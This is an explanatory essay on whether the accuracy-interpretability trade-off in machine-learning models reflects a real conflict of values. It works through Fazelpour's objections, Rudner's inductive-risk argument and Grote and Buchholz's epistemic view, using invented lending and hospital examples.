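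A mental model can be useful without being detailed. If a doctor knows that a system often misjudges patients over 60, she can check those patients and leave the rest to the system. She can learn this from using a black box, as long as its failures follow a pattern she can recognise and she finds out how her patients fared. If a system made fewer errors but they were scattered at random, she would not know which predictions to check. Designers who want the best decisions might therefore prefer a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes are easier to foresee.

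What users learn this way can go out of date. Developers regularly retrain models on new data, and an update that reduces errors overall may introduce new ones in cases where users had learned to trust the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) cites a press report about Tesla owners who were confused by changes that software updates made to their cars.

Suppose the doctor sees 500 patients under 60 and 500 over 60. She checks only the older ones, corrects half of the system's errors among them and spoils nothing. (The figures are again invented.)

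| | Errors, younger patients | Errors, older patients | Model's total | Total after her checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 100 | 110 | 60 |
| Most accurate update | 60 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Compatible update | 10 | 84 | 94 | 52 |

The most accurate update makes 30 fewer errors than the old model, but ten more errors reach patients because the new ones are among people she doesn't check. Fazelpour reports that in another 2019 study, Bansal and colleagues found that updates could improve a model's overall accuracy but make the human and the model perform worse together. The remedy is to favour updates that stay right where the old model was right. A developer can measure this as the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new one also gets right. In the example, that share is at most 94% for the most accurate update and could be 100% for the compatible one.

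The advantage of the compatible update may not last. If the doctor noticed the change and began to check the younger patients instead, the most accurate update would leave 30 errors among the younger patients and 20 among the older ones. That makes 50 in total, slightly fewer than the 52 with the compatible update. How soon she notices depends on how quickly she learns of her mistakes. A patient with a missed fracture may return within days, while a borrower may take years to default on a bad loan.

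Compatibility, like interpretability, restricts which models a developer may choose, and Fazelpour treats it as a way of making a model more interpretable in a broad sense. But a new scorecard can fail on the borrowers whom the old one judged well, while a neural network can be compatible with its predecessor. A scorecard does make the change easier to announce, because the lender can list the items whose points have changed. The loan officer would still have to work out which applicants the new points misjudge.

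### Novices, low stakes and short sessions

An obvious objection to the apartment experiments is that the participants were members of the public who received a flat fee, however accurate their estimates were. The sessions were also short, and the practice round contained no unusual apartments, so participants had no chance to learn that the model prices them badly. An experienced valuer with her own money at stake might well study the weights more closely and use them better.

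The objection has some merit, but lack of knowledge can't fully explain the results. People without a model priced the two-bathroom test case more accurately than people who had one, so participants knew enough to doubt the model's prediction. Seeing that prediction seems to have led people away from their own better judgement, and showing them the model's weights made this worse. The same could happen to professionals.

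The other studies also partly address the objection. Kaur and colleagues chose people who build models for a living, and their survey took an average of about 44 minutes. Overconfidence was still common, though experience reduced it. Bell and colleagues recruited people from the right occupations, but the surveys took only about ten minutes and the teachers had no connection with the pupils in the data. They acknowledge that the lack of real stakes may limit how far their results apply to practice.

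Longer use could change the results in either direction. A loan officer who works with the same scorecard for years may learn which applicants it misjudges, which a ten-minute survey can't measure. Or she may stop reading it after the first month, especially if it is nearly always right.

The larger limitation is that none of these experiments compared a more accurate black box with a less accurate interpretable model, as the loan example does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the predictions the same. Kaur and colleagues used two equally accurate models and tested whether people found faults in the data. Bell and colleagues measured understanding, not decisions. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a readable model makes people better at correcting it, as it did for the officer in the loan example, who caught 50 errors instead of 10. But they don't rule this out for trained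 staff with a well-designed display.

A lender could test which model leads to fewer errors in officers' final decisions by randomly assigning applications to officers using one model or the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 110 and 95 errors per thousand, it would need about 6,400 applications for each model, and more if officers differed much in skill. It would also have to wait for the loans to come due, and to lend to some applicants the officers had refused, since it could not otherwise tell which refusals were mistakes.

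## Whether a trade-off between model properties is a conflict between values

A randomised trial of the lender's two models would show how many wrong decisions each one leads to. People who write about the trade-off rarely have figures like that. They usually have the error rates of two models on test data, and they treat the gap as if it showed how many more wrong decisions would result from using the interpretable model. Fazelpour calls this step direct correspondence, the assumption that a trade-off between two properties of a model is a conflict between the values those properties stand for.

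### From a chart of models to a choice of values

Suppose a hospital's best black box misjudges 10% of patients and its best interpretable model misjudges 12%. Direct correspondence leads from these figures to a moral choice in three steps:

1. The hospital will make worse decisions with the interpretable model, because that model makes more mistakes.
2. In return, it will gain whatever people want interpretability for, such as trust, safety or fair procedures.
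3. Whoever chooses the model is therefore choosing between good decisions and those other aims, and should pick the model that matches how much each one matters.

The test results don't support any of this without three further premises. The first is that the error rate counts the mistakes the hospital cares about and the measure of interpretability serves the aims behind it. The second is that doctors' decisions get worse when the model does. The third is that the comparison still holds after the hospital has used the model for some time. Fazelpour objects to each premise.

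He also thinks the assumption explains how people divide up the work. Engineers identify the frontier, meaning the models that can't get better in one respect without getting worse in the other. Philosophers and policymakers debate which value should come first, and the outcome of that debate is used to choose a model on the frontier. By his account, London reasons this way, as do Babic and colleagues. Both rank the values at stake in a medical setting and move directly from that ranking to a choice of model.

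Technical papers still treat trade-offs between model properties as conflicts between values. *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains* (2025) has a chart much like DARPA's, with rule-based systems at one end, neural networks at the other and hybrids in between. It concludes that hybrids perform well enough without fully sacrificing "ethical explainability", but the points on the chart come from synthetic data and don't measure any ethical aim. *AI for Regulatory Affairs* (2025) is more careful. It tests real models on the classification of medical devices and acknowledges that interpretability depends on the audience. But it offers its results as a guide for regulators who prioritize accuracy, "decision transparency" or deployment at scale, as if choosing a transparent model would make a regulator's decisions transparent.

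Companies that sell black boxes have a reason to encourage the belief that a readable model always means worse decisions. If officials believe this, a company can refuse to supply a readable model and appear to be acting in the public interest. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) applies an idea from economics about people who rely on an agent whose interests differ from theirs and whose work they can't fully check. It points out that an explainable model may often perform only slightly worse, and warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value.

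### Accurate about the wrong thing

Fazelpour's first objection is that the measured property may not track what people value. Institutions often care about something they can't record directly, such as whether a patient has severe health needs or whether a child is at risk, so they train the model on a proxy that they can record. In a case Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, the proxy for a patient's need was spending on their care. Spending was an especially unreliable sign of need for Black patients, partly because of injustice, so a model could predict spending accurately and still underestimate how much care these patients needed.

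Suppose a hospital has 100 places in a care programme for 1,000 patients and wants to give them to the 100 with the greatest need. It can use a black box that predicts spending or a points score that counts chronic illnesses. (The figures are invented.)

| | Chosen patients who are among the 100 highest spenders | Chosen patients who are among the 100 neediest |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 80 | 50 |
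| Points score | 65 | 70 |

If the hospital tests both models against spending, the points score appears to make 15 fewer correct choices per hundred than the other model, but when tested against need, it makes 20 more. A committee that looked only at the spending results would debate how much accuracy to give up for a readable model, although switching to the points score would improve both accuracy and readability.

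But the points score does better here because it counts illnesses, not because it is readable. A scorecard fitted to spending would have the same flaw as the black box, and a black box fitted to a good measure of need might outperform both. Fazelpour's own example concerns the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, where changing the proxy can remove the conflict directly. For interpretability, a bad proxy means that the measured gap is unreliable, but the gap against a better measure could be smaller, larger or the same.

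The objection is also stronger in some settings than in others. A lender who predicts default predicts something very close to what he wants to avoid. COMPAS predicts arrests, but a judge cares about crimes, and the police don't arrest everyone who commits one.

A measure of interpretability can fail in the same way. Designers might count the forks in a decision tree because they expect people to trust a small tree. But Lu and colleagues found that people can lose trust in a prediction when they see that a small tree produced it. Fazelpour doubts that anyone should give up accuracy for a property that doesn't serve its purpose. Even when the property does serve its purpose, something else may serve that purpose better, as London argues about testing on several data sets.

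### The model as one member of a team

The second objection, which Fazelpour calls compositionality, is that a worse model need not lead to worse decisions. In medicine, lending and child welfare, models mostly advise people, who then decide. Fazelpour cites research finding that a human group's performance isn't strongly correlated with that of its individual members. A group whose members have different strengths can outperform its best member, and the best group may not include the best individual.

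The same can happen with a model and a loan officer. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants have a salary and 300 are self-employed. The officer knows local businesses well and misjudges only 30 of the self-employed, so the lender leaves those cases to her and lets a model decide the rest. (Again, the figures are invented.)

| | Errors, salaried | Errors, self-employed | Model deciding alone | Model and officer together |
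|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 36 | 120 | 114 |
| Model B | 56 | 90 | 146 | 86 |

Model B is much worse by itself but better for this lender, because its mistakes are in the cases that the officer handles. Computer scientists have developed methods to train models for this kind of result and to decide which cases a person should handle.

Model B could just as well be a neural network. The example supports Fazelpour's general claim that a less accurate model can improve the system, but the model only has to be complementary, not interpretable. His case for interpretability also requires that people who understand a model be better at combining its advice with their own knowledge. He cites Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia work as a case where designers traded accuracy for understanding for this purpose. It isn't a good example, because their GAM with pair terms was slightly more accurate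 than the random forest. The 1990s researchers who chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network are a better example, although they did so to avoid hidden dangers and never measured whether doctors made better decisions as a result.

### Losses that pay back later

Fazelpour's third objection is that a fixed test set doesn't capture how users, applicants and models change over time. He gives two examples from debates about fairness. Moving a team towards equal representation can lower its performance if it starts out very homogeneous, but improve it once the team is fairly diverse, so a short-term loss may lead to a long-term gain. In lending, a bank might equalise approval rates between two groups by lending to people who can't repay. Their defaults would damage their credit records and widen the gap that the bank wanted to close.

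For interpretability, his main examples are updates that break users' expectations and Rudin's point that analysts can keep improving a model they understand. To illustrate the second, suppose a black box misclassifies 10% of borrowers every year. A scorecard misclassifies 12% in its first year, but its users keep finding errors in the data, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a year. After five years, both models have made the same total number of mistakes, and from then on the scorecard is ahead. If its error rate falls by only half a point a year, it takes nine years to catch up.

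So a lender that replaces its models every three years would never recover the loss. The comparison also assumes that the black box stays the same, but its developers could retrain it on new loans. Rudin's manhole project suggests that readable models help people correct their data, but it doesn't establish how quickly such improvements come or how long they last.

### The conflicts that Fazelpour grants

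Fazelpour accepts that values do sometimes conflict, and he thinks that looking at the whole system reveals conflicts that a chart of models leaves out. Letting more people challenge a decision can improve it, but it takes time and can undermine a group's cohesion. A team needs members who differ, but too much variety can make it unstable.

Precision can cause problems too. A university whose staff disagree about what makes a "good applicant" can leave the phrase vague and let each panel use its discretion. A model needs a definition, and choosing one may reopen a dispute that the vagueness had let staff avoid. Fazelpour raises this objection to Kleinberg and co-authors' 2018 argument that algorithms make it possible to "precisely quantify" trade-offs between society's goals.

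He also grants that people can sometimes infer the quality of decisions from the quality of the model. If a bank's software approves small loans with no human involved, the second objection hardly applies. He thinks deciding when it is safe to leave out the rest of the system is itself a value judgement.

The dispute has legal consequences. Under American discrimination law, a company can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it serves a legitimate aim that other means can't adequately serve. If direct correspondence were true, a company could support this defence with a chart showing that every alternative model is less accurate. Fazelpour would also ask how the company's staff use the model, what it predicts and how it has changed, since the justification may lapse when conditions change. He notes that the usual documentation of models and data sets doesn't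 cover how people and models work together.

### The argument from inductive risk

Fazelpour questions what a trade-off between models measures. Other philosophers accept that accuracy and interpretability conflict, and ask what kind of reason could settle how much of each to have. Many of them hold that moral or social values must settle it, and rely on an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner made famous. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

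1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner compared a factory test for whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a test for whether a batch of belt buckles has defects. People would demand much stronger evidence about the drug. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Scientists often hide the judgement about how much evidence is enough behind a convention, such as accepting results at the 5% level, but Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

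An obvious objection is that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to act on it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks that, for practical reasons, these advisers can't avoid value judgements.

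Rudner's opponents wanted to keep ethics out of the stage at which scientists justify their claims. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had reserved this stage for reason and evidence alone. She holds that values could not be completely excluded even there. Later work extended the argument from the final decision to accept a hypothesis to the choice of methods and standards that affect that decision.

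In machine learning, the judgement is often visible as a number. Suppose an applicant has a probability p of defaulting. If a default costs D and turning away a good borrower costs R, lending has an expected cost of p × D, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. The lender should refuse when

p > R / (R + D).

A lender who refuses everyone with a default risk above 20% is treating a default as four times as bad as a wrong refusal. If he also counted the harm to the people he turns away, he might treat a default as only twice as bad, and the threshold would rise to 33%. He can't determine from data on past loans whether he should count that harm.

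A developer who lets the model report probabilities still has to decide how bad each error is, because training requires a loss function that assigns a penalty to each error. The Prindle Institute (2021) describes the philosopher Koray Karaca's distinction between cost-sensitive training, which gives errors different weights, and cost-insensitive training, which gives them all the same weight. Karaca holds that whoever sets the weights makes a moral judgement. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement, since it means counting a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary test.

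The weights can also decide which model appears to be better. Suppose two models make the following mistakes on 1,000 borrowers.

| | Missed defaults | Wrong refusals | Total errors | Cost if a default counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 60 | 90 | 150 | 330 |
| Scorecard | 50 | 110 | 160 | 310 |

The ensemble is one percentage point more accurate than the scorecard. But if a default is more than twice as bad as a wrong refusal, the scorecard does less harm, and the lender loses nothing by choosing it.

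In other cases, the interpretable model still does worse when errors are weighted. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares XGBoost with a largely rule-based system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The system settles 93.5% of kidneys with interpretable rules. Its accuracy is 1.4 percentage points lower than XGBoost's, mostly because it wrongly keeps more kidneys in the standard order of offers. Its average decision cost is 9.1% higher. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a difference in percentage points and the second is a relative increase. If XGBoost misjudged 15.4% of kidneys, for example, a further 1.4 points would also be 9.1% more mistakes. According to the paper, doing well on past cases is also not enough to ensure good recommendations in future.

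### Biddle's list of value judgements

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applied this tradition to models that predict reoffending. His legal example is Wisconsin v. Loomis, a case about the use of a proprietary algorithm in criminal sentencing. He argues that such systems involve values in much the same way as human decisions do, because people have to make trade-offs when they design them. As Grote and Buchholz summarise his paper, developers face these trade-offs when they

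- turn a practical problem into something a model can predict,
- select data for training and testing,
- balance accuracy against interpretability,
- choose a definition of fairness,
- decide how to present the results, and
- settle how open to be about the system once it is in use.

According to Biddle, some of these trade-offs are unavoidable in principle, though he doesn't commit to which ones. *On values in fairness optimization with machine learning* finds values deeper in the process, in the reasons that justify choosing one optimisation method over another.

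Biddle and Fazelpour both want ethical reflection throughout the design of a system, but they disagree about the third item on the list, or at least about how to read it. Biddle treats balancing accuracy against interpretability as a choice that expresses values. Fazelpour would reply that nobody can tell which values are at stake until they know how people will use the model. His first two objections still fit well with inductive risk. Rudner asked how serious a mistake would be, and the mistakes that harm patients are mistakes in their treatment, so a model's error does them no harm if a doctor catches it.

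### A trade-off without a moral choice

In a 2025 preprint, Grote and Buchholz argue that accuracy and interpretability can sometimes be balanced without moral values. They separate moral and social values from epistemic ones, which help people acquire true beliefs. Accuracy and interpretability both count as epistemic.

They hold that a trade-off exists only when nobody can fully achieve two aims together and the choice between them is hard, in the sense that each option is better than the other in some respects. Their example is a government that wants to test a new policy by randomly assigning people to it. Random assignment gives the most reliable estimate of the policy's effects, but it leaves half of the participants with what looks like an inferior policy. If another study design gave equally reliable results without that unfairness, the government would face no trade-off.

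A developer can therefore escape a trade-off by removing either condition. Grote and Buchholz suggest three ways to remove the first:

- Work with structured data and meaningful inputs, so that an interpretable model can match the best black box. The three-rule list that matched COMPAS is their example.
- Build knowledge of the subject into a neural network, as the prototype model for mammograms does. They admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, since the network is no longer simple.
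- Start with a complicated model, learn over time which parts of it matter, and then train a simpler one to imitate it.

Grote and Buchholz's main example of removing the second condition is AlphaFold, a neural network system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Biologists want both accurate predictions and an understanding of how proteins fold. They are far from that understanding, and a readable decision tree would be no use for predicting structures. Grote and Buchholz regard AlphaFold as an instrument whose predictions are hypotheses that researchers still need to check by determining the structure experimentally. For that purpose, they say, accuracy clearly matters more, so the choice isn't hard and there is no genuine trade-off. They note that other philosophers dispute this view of AlphaFold. They also suggest that researchers might later distil AlphaFold into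 a simpler model, though nobody had tried this when they wrote.

They don't claim that all machine learning is free of moral values, and they accept that some cases may have no epistemic solution. They also leave out foundation models, such as large language models, because developers train these on so much of the internet that it is hard to tell whether a correct answer reflects general ability or memorization. They think it is too early to analyse a trade-off with accuracy in these models, because accuracy has no settled meaning there.

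### Does a well-defined purpose remove the value judgement?

Grote and Buchholz are clearly right about some cases. If a scorecard and an ensemble are equally accurate, a lender can use the scorecard without deciding how much accuracy matters. In that case, Biddle's third item involves no balancing, even if the other five do.

The two models are seldom equally accurate, so someone has to decide that the difference is too small to matter. If the gap is half a percentage point, 50 more people in every 10,000 get a wrong prediction. Whether that is negligible depends on whether they get the wrong advertisement or the wrong diagnosis. Rudner's examples of the drug and the belt buckles likewise differ in how serious a mistake would be. The first way out therefore avoids a moral judgement only if the interpretable model is at least as accurate, or if nobody could reasonably care about the difference.

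The second way out has a different problem, because an easy choice can still rest on moral values. Nobody hesitates to demand stronger evidence about a poison than about a belt buckle, but that is because people might die. By showing that a choice is easy, Grote and Buchholz show that it isn't a trade-off as they define one, but they also need to show that it is easy for epistemic reasons.

AlphaFold probably passes this test, as long as the aim is only to find out what shape proteins have. Bruce Wavell made a similar objection to Rudner, arguing that Rudner's examples show a role for ethics in industry and medicine but not in research that aims only to advance knowledge. Different fields can also settle the trade-off in opposite ways for epistemic reasons. According to *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), sociologists accept less efficient methods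 to preserve interpretability and sound inference, whereas machine learning researchers give up interpretability for a higher place on a leaderboard. Sociologists want to know why something happens, which a more accurate prediction may not explain.

The line between pure and applied research is not always clear, though. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a competition to predict how people's lives turn out, in which even the best entries did poorly. Organisers and readers might only want to know how predictable lives are. But wrongly concluding that lives are unpredictable could lead governments to neglect useful policies, and wrongly concluding that they are predictable could lead governments to waste money on algorithms that don't work. The paper argues that weighing these risks inevitably involves value judgements. AlphaFold's predictions carry less of this risk as long as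 researchers check them experimentally before relying on them.

Decisions about loans and hospital beds are further from pure research. Grote and Buchholz say that the trade-off can be resolved if the developer has specified the purpose and the setting well. To do this, a hospital has to decide which patients count, how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, and whether patients are entitled to reasons. Its engineers may well then be able to choose a model without further moral reflection, but the hospital will have done most of that reflection in writing the specification. Grote and Buchholz's method allows for this, since one of its steps is to identify the moral values connected with each aim.

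So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Biddle's view fits decisions about what a model is for and how much loss is tolerable, while Grote and Buchholz's fits the later choice of model. Grote and Buchholz's view also has a practical advantage, because a hospital that starts by debating how many lives it would sacrifice to understand its model may never find out that an interpretable model would have been just as accurate on its data.

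### How much evidence a gain for the whole system needs

Fazelpour claims that giving up accuracy in a model can improve decisions, and a single realistic example would be enough to show that this is possible. He also claims that it happens in many cases. For interpretability, the evidence for this is mixed, because people in experiments often failed to correct models whose workings they could see. Grote and Buchholz say they are cautiously sceptical about his approach for this reason.

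Their scepticism also weakens their own position. They warn against concluding from the same experiments that interpretability is useless, because most participants were novices with little at stake. But if the experiments are too artificial to show that interpretability doesn't help, they can't show that it does either. Grote and Buchholz argue for interpretability in medical imaging on the grounds that doctors need to know when to distrust a model, and this argument depends on the same missing evidence as Fazelpour's.

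Until better evidence arrives, it is sensible for a hospital to choose the more accurate model if the gap is large, because accuracy is at least something it can measure. But if the interpretable model makes only five more mistakes per thousand patients, small differences in how doctors use the two models could easily outweigh the gap, and the test scores are weak evidence of which model is better for patients. Choosing by accuracy also assumes that doctors correct both models equally well, an empirical claim that a test on stored records can't support. Fazelpour's second objection gives the hospital a reason to compare the models with its own staff before it treats the accuracy gap as a loss to its patients, but it doesn't establish that the interpretable model would be better for them.
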